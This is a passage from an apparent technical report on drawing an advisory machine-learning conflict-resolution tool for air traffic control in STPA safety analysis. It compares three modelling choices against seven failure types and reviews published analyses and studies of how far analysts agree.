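Gaube and colleagues write that the AI can work autonomously, so that air traffic controllers do not have to simulate flight paths mentally. This would reduce their workload but also their practice in the skill they need to judge a proposed climb. An advisory that appears too late can also make review infeasible while every system is working normally, although Gaube and colleagues say that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in air traffic control, and discuss backup systems for serious failures.

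The systemic layer could provide some of the evidence that the experiments lack. The framework's primary measure is safety incidents, but it also calls for logs of AI errors that do not lead to incidents. Developers could replay recorded traffic to judge the tool itself, and engineers could use the same method to count how many unsafe advisories air traffic controllers had accepted. They would need to replay accepted advisories as well as refused ones, because the errors that controllers missed are among the advisories they accepted.

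## Does the choice of model change what the analysis finds?

Air traffic controllers will miss some bad advice, so the analyst has to find as many of its causes as possible before the tool enters service. Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that a mistake about who controls whom usually has little effect on the results. They reason that an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will skip it when listing unsafe control actions, but will find the same scenarios in the next step, when looking for missing or delayed feedback.

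If this argument is right for advisory-only tools, the choice among the three models is mostly a matter of preference. But the argument covers only missing or late messages.

### Testing the claim on the proposed climb

The argument holds when the tool gives no advisory. Suppose the analyst has drawn the resolution tool as a feedback channel, so it has no unsafe control actions of its own. The analyst still lists UCA-1, in which the air traffic controller gives no clearance while A and B are converging. The analyst can trace this to missing feedback, and the missing feedback to the new route that was absent from the training data. The same method finds a late advisory, starting from the clearance that comes too late.

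This reasoning applies only if the message contributes to an unsafe action by the person who receives it, because the analyst works backward from that action. All 11 unsafe advisories in the running example meet this condition, since each could lead to one of the air traffic controller's unsafe clearances.

When the tool's proposal is wrong, meeting the condition does not ensure that the analysis examines the tool. The analyst starts from UCA-2, the climb into C's path, and asks why the air traffic controller thought the higher level was free. A plausible answer is that another crew was calling and the air traffic controller didn't look at the arriving traffic. This explanation is true and complete, but it doesn't involve the tool. It leads to a requirement for better training, while the tool still omits aircraft that have not yet entered the sector. An analyst who had listed the proposal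 itself as an unsafe control action would have had to explain why the tool made it.

The table extends the test to seven problems. Each entry gives the step at which the method prompts an analyst to examine the tool's part in the problem. Step 3 is the search for unsafe control actions, and step 4 the search for loss scenarios. In the row on conflicting advice, air traffic controllers at two working positions are responsible for aircraft A and B. The tool proposes "climb A" to one controller and "climb B" to the other, and if both accept, the aircraft meet 1,000 feet higher.

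| Problem | Feedback channel | Input to the process model | STPA controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing advisory | Step 4, as missing feedback | Step 4, as a false belief based on silence | Step 3 |
| Late advisory | Step 4, as delayed feedback | Step 4, as a belief formed too late | Step 3 |
| Wrong proposal | Nothing reliably prompts it | Step 4, if the analyst lists the beliefs that make acceptance safe | Step 3 |
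| Stale display | Step 4, as delayed feedback | Step 4, as a false belief that the display is current | Step 3 |
| Rejected good advice | Step 4, as correct feedback ignored | Step 4, as correct information ignored | Step 4, as a control action not carried out |
| Conflicting advice to two working positions | Nothing prompts a comparison of the two advisories | Step 4, as a false belief about the other person's plans | Step 3, if the diagram shows both positions |
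| Retraining on acceptance logs | Nothing points to the logs | Nothing points to the logs | Step 4, as a control algorithm that gets worse; step 3 if the diagram includes the developers |

With the controller model, the analysis finds most of the problems one STPA step earlier than with the feedback model. It does not find rejected good advice any earlier, and it can make a sensible refusal look like a fault. The feedback model handles that case rather well, because one of the standard questions in step 4 is whether someone received correct feedback and ignored it.

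The row on retraining is less clear-cut, because Leveson and Thomas include changes over time in their list of sensor problems. An analyst using the feedback model could well ask what happens when the developers update the tool. But that question is only about the tool, so it doesn't lead the analyst to consider the air traffic controllers, whose habits of accepting and rejecting advice become the next version's training data.

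### Limits of the diagram and limits of the analyst

Some of these gaps come from the diagram, so giving the analyst more time would not close them. A sensor in STPA is a point on a feedback arrow. It has no control algorithm, so the analyst cannot use the diagram to examine why the tool selected a climb instead of a turn. Nothing in the diagram controls the sensor either, so the analyst cannot show the air traffic controller switching the tool off or the developers retraining it.

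Giving the tool its own box solves most of this, whatever label the analyst puts on its output. Leveson and Thomas allow "other information" to come from another STPA controller, so a tool can have a goal, inputs and a control algorithm even if its advice isn't modelled as a control action. Much of the difference between the models therefore comes from whether the tool has its own box, and less from how its output is labelled.

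None of the three models can show the conflicting advice, "climb A" to one person and "climb B" to the other, if the analyst combines the two working positions into a single "air traffic control" box. Analysts often combine several people into one box to keep a diagram readable, as Leveson and Thomas do with the pilots in a flight crew.

Other gaps appear only because an analyst stops too soon. An analyst using the feedback model can write out the predictions behind the climb and discover that one is false, but will miss it if they hurry and write only "did not check arriving traffic".

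A hurried analyst can miss causes under any of the models, but which causes depends on the model. Under the STPA controller model, the analyst may attribute UCA-1 to the tool missing the conflict and never ask why the air traffic controller had stopped scanning the radar display. The analysis then produces a requirement for more accurate software, which leaves the air traffic controller just as unprepared for the next conflict that the software misses. Under the process-model approach, the easy mistake is to list only the air traffic controller's false beliefs and omit the beliefs that the controller never formed.

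### What the extra rows add

The running example has seven unsafe control actions, all clearances, when the tool is modeled as feedback or other information. Modeling it as an STPA controller adds the 11 unsafe advisories, for a total of 18.

The extra rows reveal no new unsafe clearances. The 11 advisories lead to six of the seven clearances already in the table, and the seventh, sending A back down too early, can happen without bad advice. The extra rows do add questions about how the tool could contribute to an unsafe clearance.

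The argument about labels directly covers two of the 11, a missing advisory and a late one. A third, the proposal that vanishes while the air traffic controller is speaking, is close to missing feedback. The other eight involve wrong content, proposals that distract from a more urgent conflict, or proposals that appear too early, in the wrong order or for too long. An analyst might find some of these through the longer lists of feedback problems in step 4, but the argument about labels doesn't guarantee this.

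### How published analyses draw equipment that advises

In the In-Trail Procedure for oceanic flights, the equipment only informs the crew about the other aircraft. Fleming and colleagues tabulate unsafe control actions for the flight crew but not for the equipment. Their diagram lists TCAS inside the aircraft, along with "other sensors". Leveson, a co-author, had drawn TCAS as an STPA controller in 2004. The two drawings need not contradict each other, because the earlier analysis was about TCAS itself, which was only part of the background to the procedure studied later.

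The analysis closest to the running example concerns interval management, a way of spacing aircraft in a stream of traffic. In the ground-based version, software proposes speeds to air traffic controllers, who may pass them on to the crews. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied STPA to interval management in 2013. *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar, 2013) assesses that work for the FAA. It is a useful outside view, although MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which carried out the assessment, disclosed a contractual relationship with the group.

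The MIT group found 43 unsafe control actions for the ground-based version. The ones that Harkleroad and colleagues discuss concern clearances that air traffic control gives or fails to give, but the analysis also covered the software. One requirement deals with what air traffic control should do about an unsafe advisory. The group also found that the software might not receive changes to flight plans or headings that controllers had assigned, and so could base its advice on outdated information.

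The review also describes two false beliefs an air traffic controller might hold about the tool: that the software had checked its speed advisories for conflicts, and that no advisory meant no change of speed was needed. The concept of operations supports neither belief, because it makes air traffic control responsible for separation at all times. This is modest evidence for the claim about labels, since an analyst who starts from clearances can evidently learn a good deal about the tool behind them.

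The analysis missed a problem that Harkleroad and colleagues point out: the new speed advisories could cover other information on the air traffic controller's display. The analysis included a general requirement that the software must not interfere with existing systems, but the reviewers doubted that this was specific enough. None of the three models would reliably lead an analyst to the problem, because an advisory can be correct, on time and properly understood and still hide the symbol for another aircraft.

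In the airborne version of interval management, the group found a problem similar to the conflicting proposals to two working positions. Air traffic controllers in separate facilities could each assign a spacing goal that was safe by itself, but the aircraft could come into conflict later when their paths crossed or merged. The group suggested showing each facility the other's active clearances, or having software check them for conflicts. Both remedies would also suit the resolution tool.

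### Terminology, detail and expert review

The word "controller" caused trouble in this project too. The MIT group wrote "air traffic controller" in full for the person and "control agent" for the general STPA term, and Harkleroad and colleagues recommend that analysts either use distinct terms or state which meaning applies. This matters for an advisory tool because "the controller gives a late advisory" could describe the software or the person, and the two need different remedies.

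The review also shows how quickly an analysis grows. The group condensed the 43 unsafe control actions into nine safety constraints and expanded each constraint into 30 to 60 requirements. That makes 270 to 540 requirements in all, or about 6 to 13 for each unsafe control action. At the same rate, the 11 extra rows for the resolution tool would add roughly 70 to 140 requirements. Far fewer would probably be useful, because Harkleroad and colleagues found that many requirements overlapped. They also found that STPA offered no direct way to identify the duplicates.

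Some requirements contained details that could not have come from the control structure. One specified a precise accuracy for the positions that aircraft broadcast, and the reviewers could not tell where the figure came from. Another came from existing requirements for TCAS. Analysts can use a control structure to find the right questions, but someone who knows the equipment has to answer them.

The MIT group knew STPA well but were not specialists in air traffic control and had only occasional access to people who were. Harkleroad and colleagues recommend full-time support from at least one such specialist. Analyzing a learned tool also calls for someone who prepared the tool's inputs. That person would know that the program ignores C until C enters the sector, which an air traffic controller may not know.

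### Newer projects and medicine

Researchers have not yet settled which method to use for learned assistants. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) describes a European project whose cases include digital assistance for air traffic control. In September 2024, 21 project members tried bow-tie diagrams, which show threats on one side of an undesired event and consequences on the other, and concluded that the technique was unsuitable for higher levels of automation. Among the alternatives, the consortium suggests STPA for air traffic control automation and decision-making tools, but says that the assistants are not mature enough to determine which method works best.

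*A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) uses STPA scenarios to compare ways of assigning responsibility for collision avoidance in air traffic management for urban air mobility. The alternatives in the thesis are different systems, in which different people or machines do the work, whereas redrawing the resolution tool changes only the diagram. An analyst could still borrow the technique of taking one scenario through each alternative in turn, as the table above does on a small scale.

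Examples from medicine fit less closely. The breast-screening robot that Stefanakos and colleagues analyzed physically supports the patient, so it is not advisory-only, but the way they divided the analysis is still relevant. They used SHARD's guide words to examine the robot's services and STPA to examine the actions of the people around it. This let them check the machine's outputs systematically without listing them as unsafe control actions. *From Silos to Systems*, by contrast, counts a false alarm to a physician as an unsafe control action.

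None of these analyses drew the same advisory tool in more than one way and compared the findings.

### How far analysts agree

A comparison would be hard to interpret without knowing how much two analyses differ when the diagrams are the same. Harkleroad and colleagues did not measure this, but their expert impression from one project was that trained analysts could repeat the early steps of STPA, including the control structure and the list of unsafe control actions. They thought analysts could also repeatably identify some causes in deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way. They were less confident about the requirements, which seemed to come from a somewhat ad hoc process.

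If the impression is correct, it is a reason to examine proposals in step 3. When a wrong proposal is left to step 4, finding it depends on an analyst's account of what a busy controller might believe, which is hard to predict. Different teams are more likely to agree on a step 3 row in which the tool proposes an occupied level.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton measured how well 30 expert analysts agreed when using CAST, an accident investigation method based on the same theory as STPA, and two other methods. The analysts spent a total of 180 hours applying the three methods. They agreed significantly more when using CAST, but the correlations for all three methods were only weak to moderate. Agreement on STPA could be lower still, because analysts have to imagine what could happen rather than investigate what did. Tests of STPA have also found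 weak to moderate consistency when the same people repeat an analysis.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger project in which specialists from the FAA, EASA, ICAO, NASA and Brazil's aviation authority applied STPA to real systems, both alone and in groups. The organizers compared the results with those of standard methods and with weaknesses found in operation that neither side had known about. The specialists found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked, but the test was not fully independent because Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The project could have provided a better figure for how closely specialists' analyses match, but its key findings compare STPA with other methods and do not include such a measure.

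No study described here compares the three models under controlled conditions, with similar teams, the same tool and only the diagram changed. Such an experiment would need several teams for each model, because teams using the same diagram may find different loss scenarios. Suppose two teams with the feedback diagram each find 20 scenarios, 12 of them in common. If a team with the STPA controller diagram also finds 20 and shares 12 with each of the other teams, the diagram has made no visible difference. The organizers could also plant the table's seven problems in a description of the tool and count how many each team finds.

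### Choosing a model

Without such an experiment, the rules below rest on the worked example and a few published analyses. They are a reasonable way to avoid known gaps, but another analyst could defend a different choice.

The feedback model is usually enough for an alert or a prediction, because the likely problems are missing, late or inaccurate messages, which step 4 handles well. The analyst should also ask one question from the process-model approach, namely what the air traffic controller will conclude when the tool shows nothing.

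In step 3, the analyst should check a tool's proposed clearance against all four categories of unsafe control action, however the arrow is labelled. The feedback model does not reliably prompt the analyst to examine a wrong proposal, and the process-model approach does so only if the analyst lists the beliefs that make acceptance safe. The check adds eleven rows, which is little work for making sure that wrong proposals are examined. If colleagues object to a diagram that places a machine above a person, the analyst can draw the advice as other information and keep the rows as a checklist. A ranked list of options needs the same treatment, with an extra entry for a list that omits the safest clearance.

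The air traffic controller should remain an STPA controller in every version of the model. An analyst who models the person as an actuator misses the scenarios in which refusing the advice is the right decision.

Many tools need a combination of models. A tool that displays both "280 seconds" and "climb A by 1,000 feet" sends two kinds of message, so the analyst can draw a separate arrow for each and treat them differently. If the tool serves several working positions, each position needs its own box. If the developers retrain it on operational records, they also need a box, with an arrow for the records.

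When time is short, the analyst should start with the air traffic controller's unsafe clearances, because every model depends on them, and then turn to the unsafe proposals. The analyst can save the detailed work on beliefs for cases where the air traffic controller would probably not notice the error, such as a proposal based on the same wrong flight plan that the air traffic controller would use to check it.

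Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document important assumptions with the control structure. For an advisory-only tool, the record should include:

- the label on each arrow from the tool and the reason for it, for example that air traffic controllers may ignore the advice
- the assumption behind the tool's rows, such as that the air traffic controller follows every advisory
- the step at which the analyst examined each problem in the table, including any that the method did not prompt
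- the people who supplied the facts about the traffic, the tool's inputs and its training data
- the changes that would reopen the choice, such as a new recipient for the advisories or a function that can send clearances

The last item matters because an assumption can become false after the analysis is finished. Poh argues that engineers should keep checking the assumptions behind a design once the system is in operation. For example, if a manager later makes the advisories binding, an analyst who labeled them as feedback has to go back to step 3.
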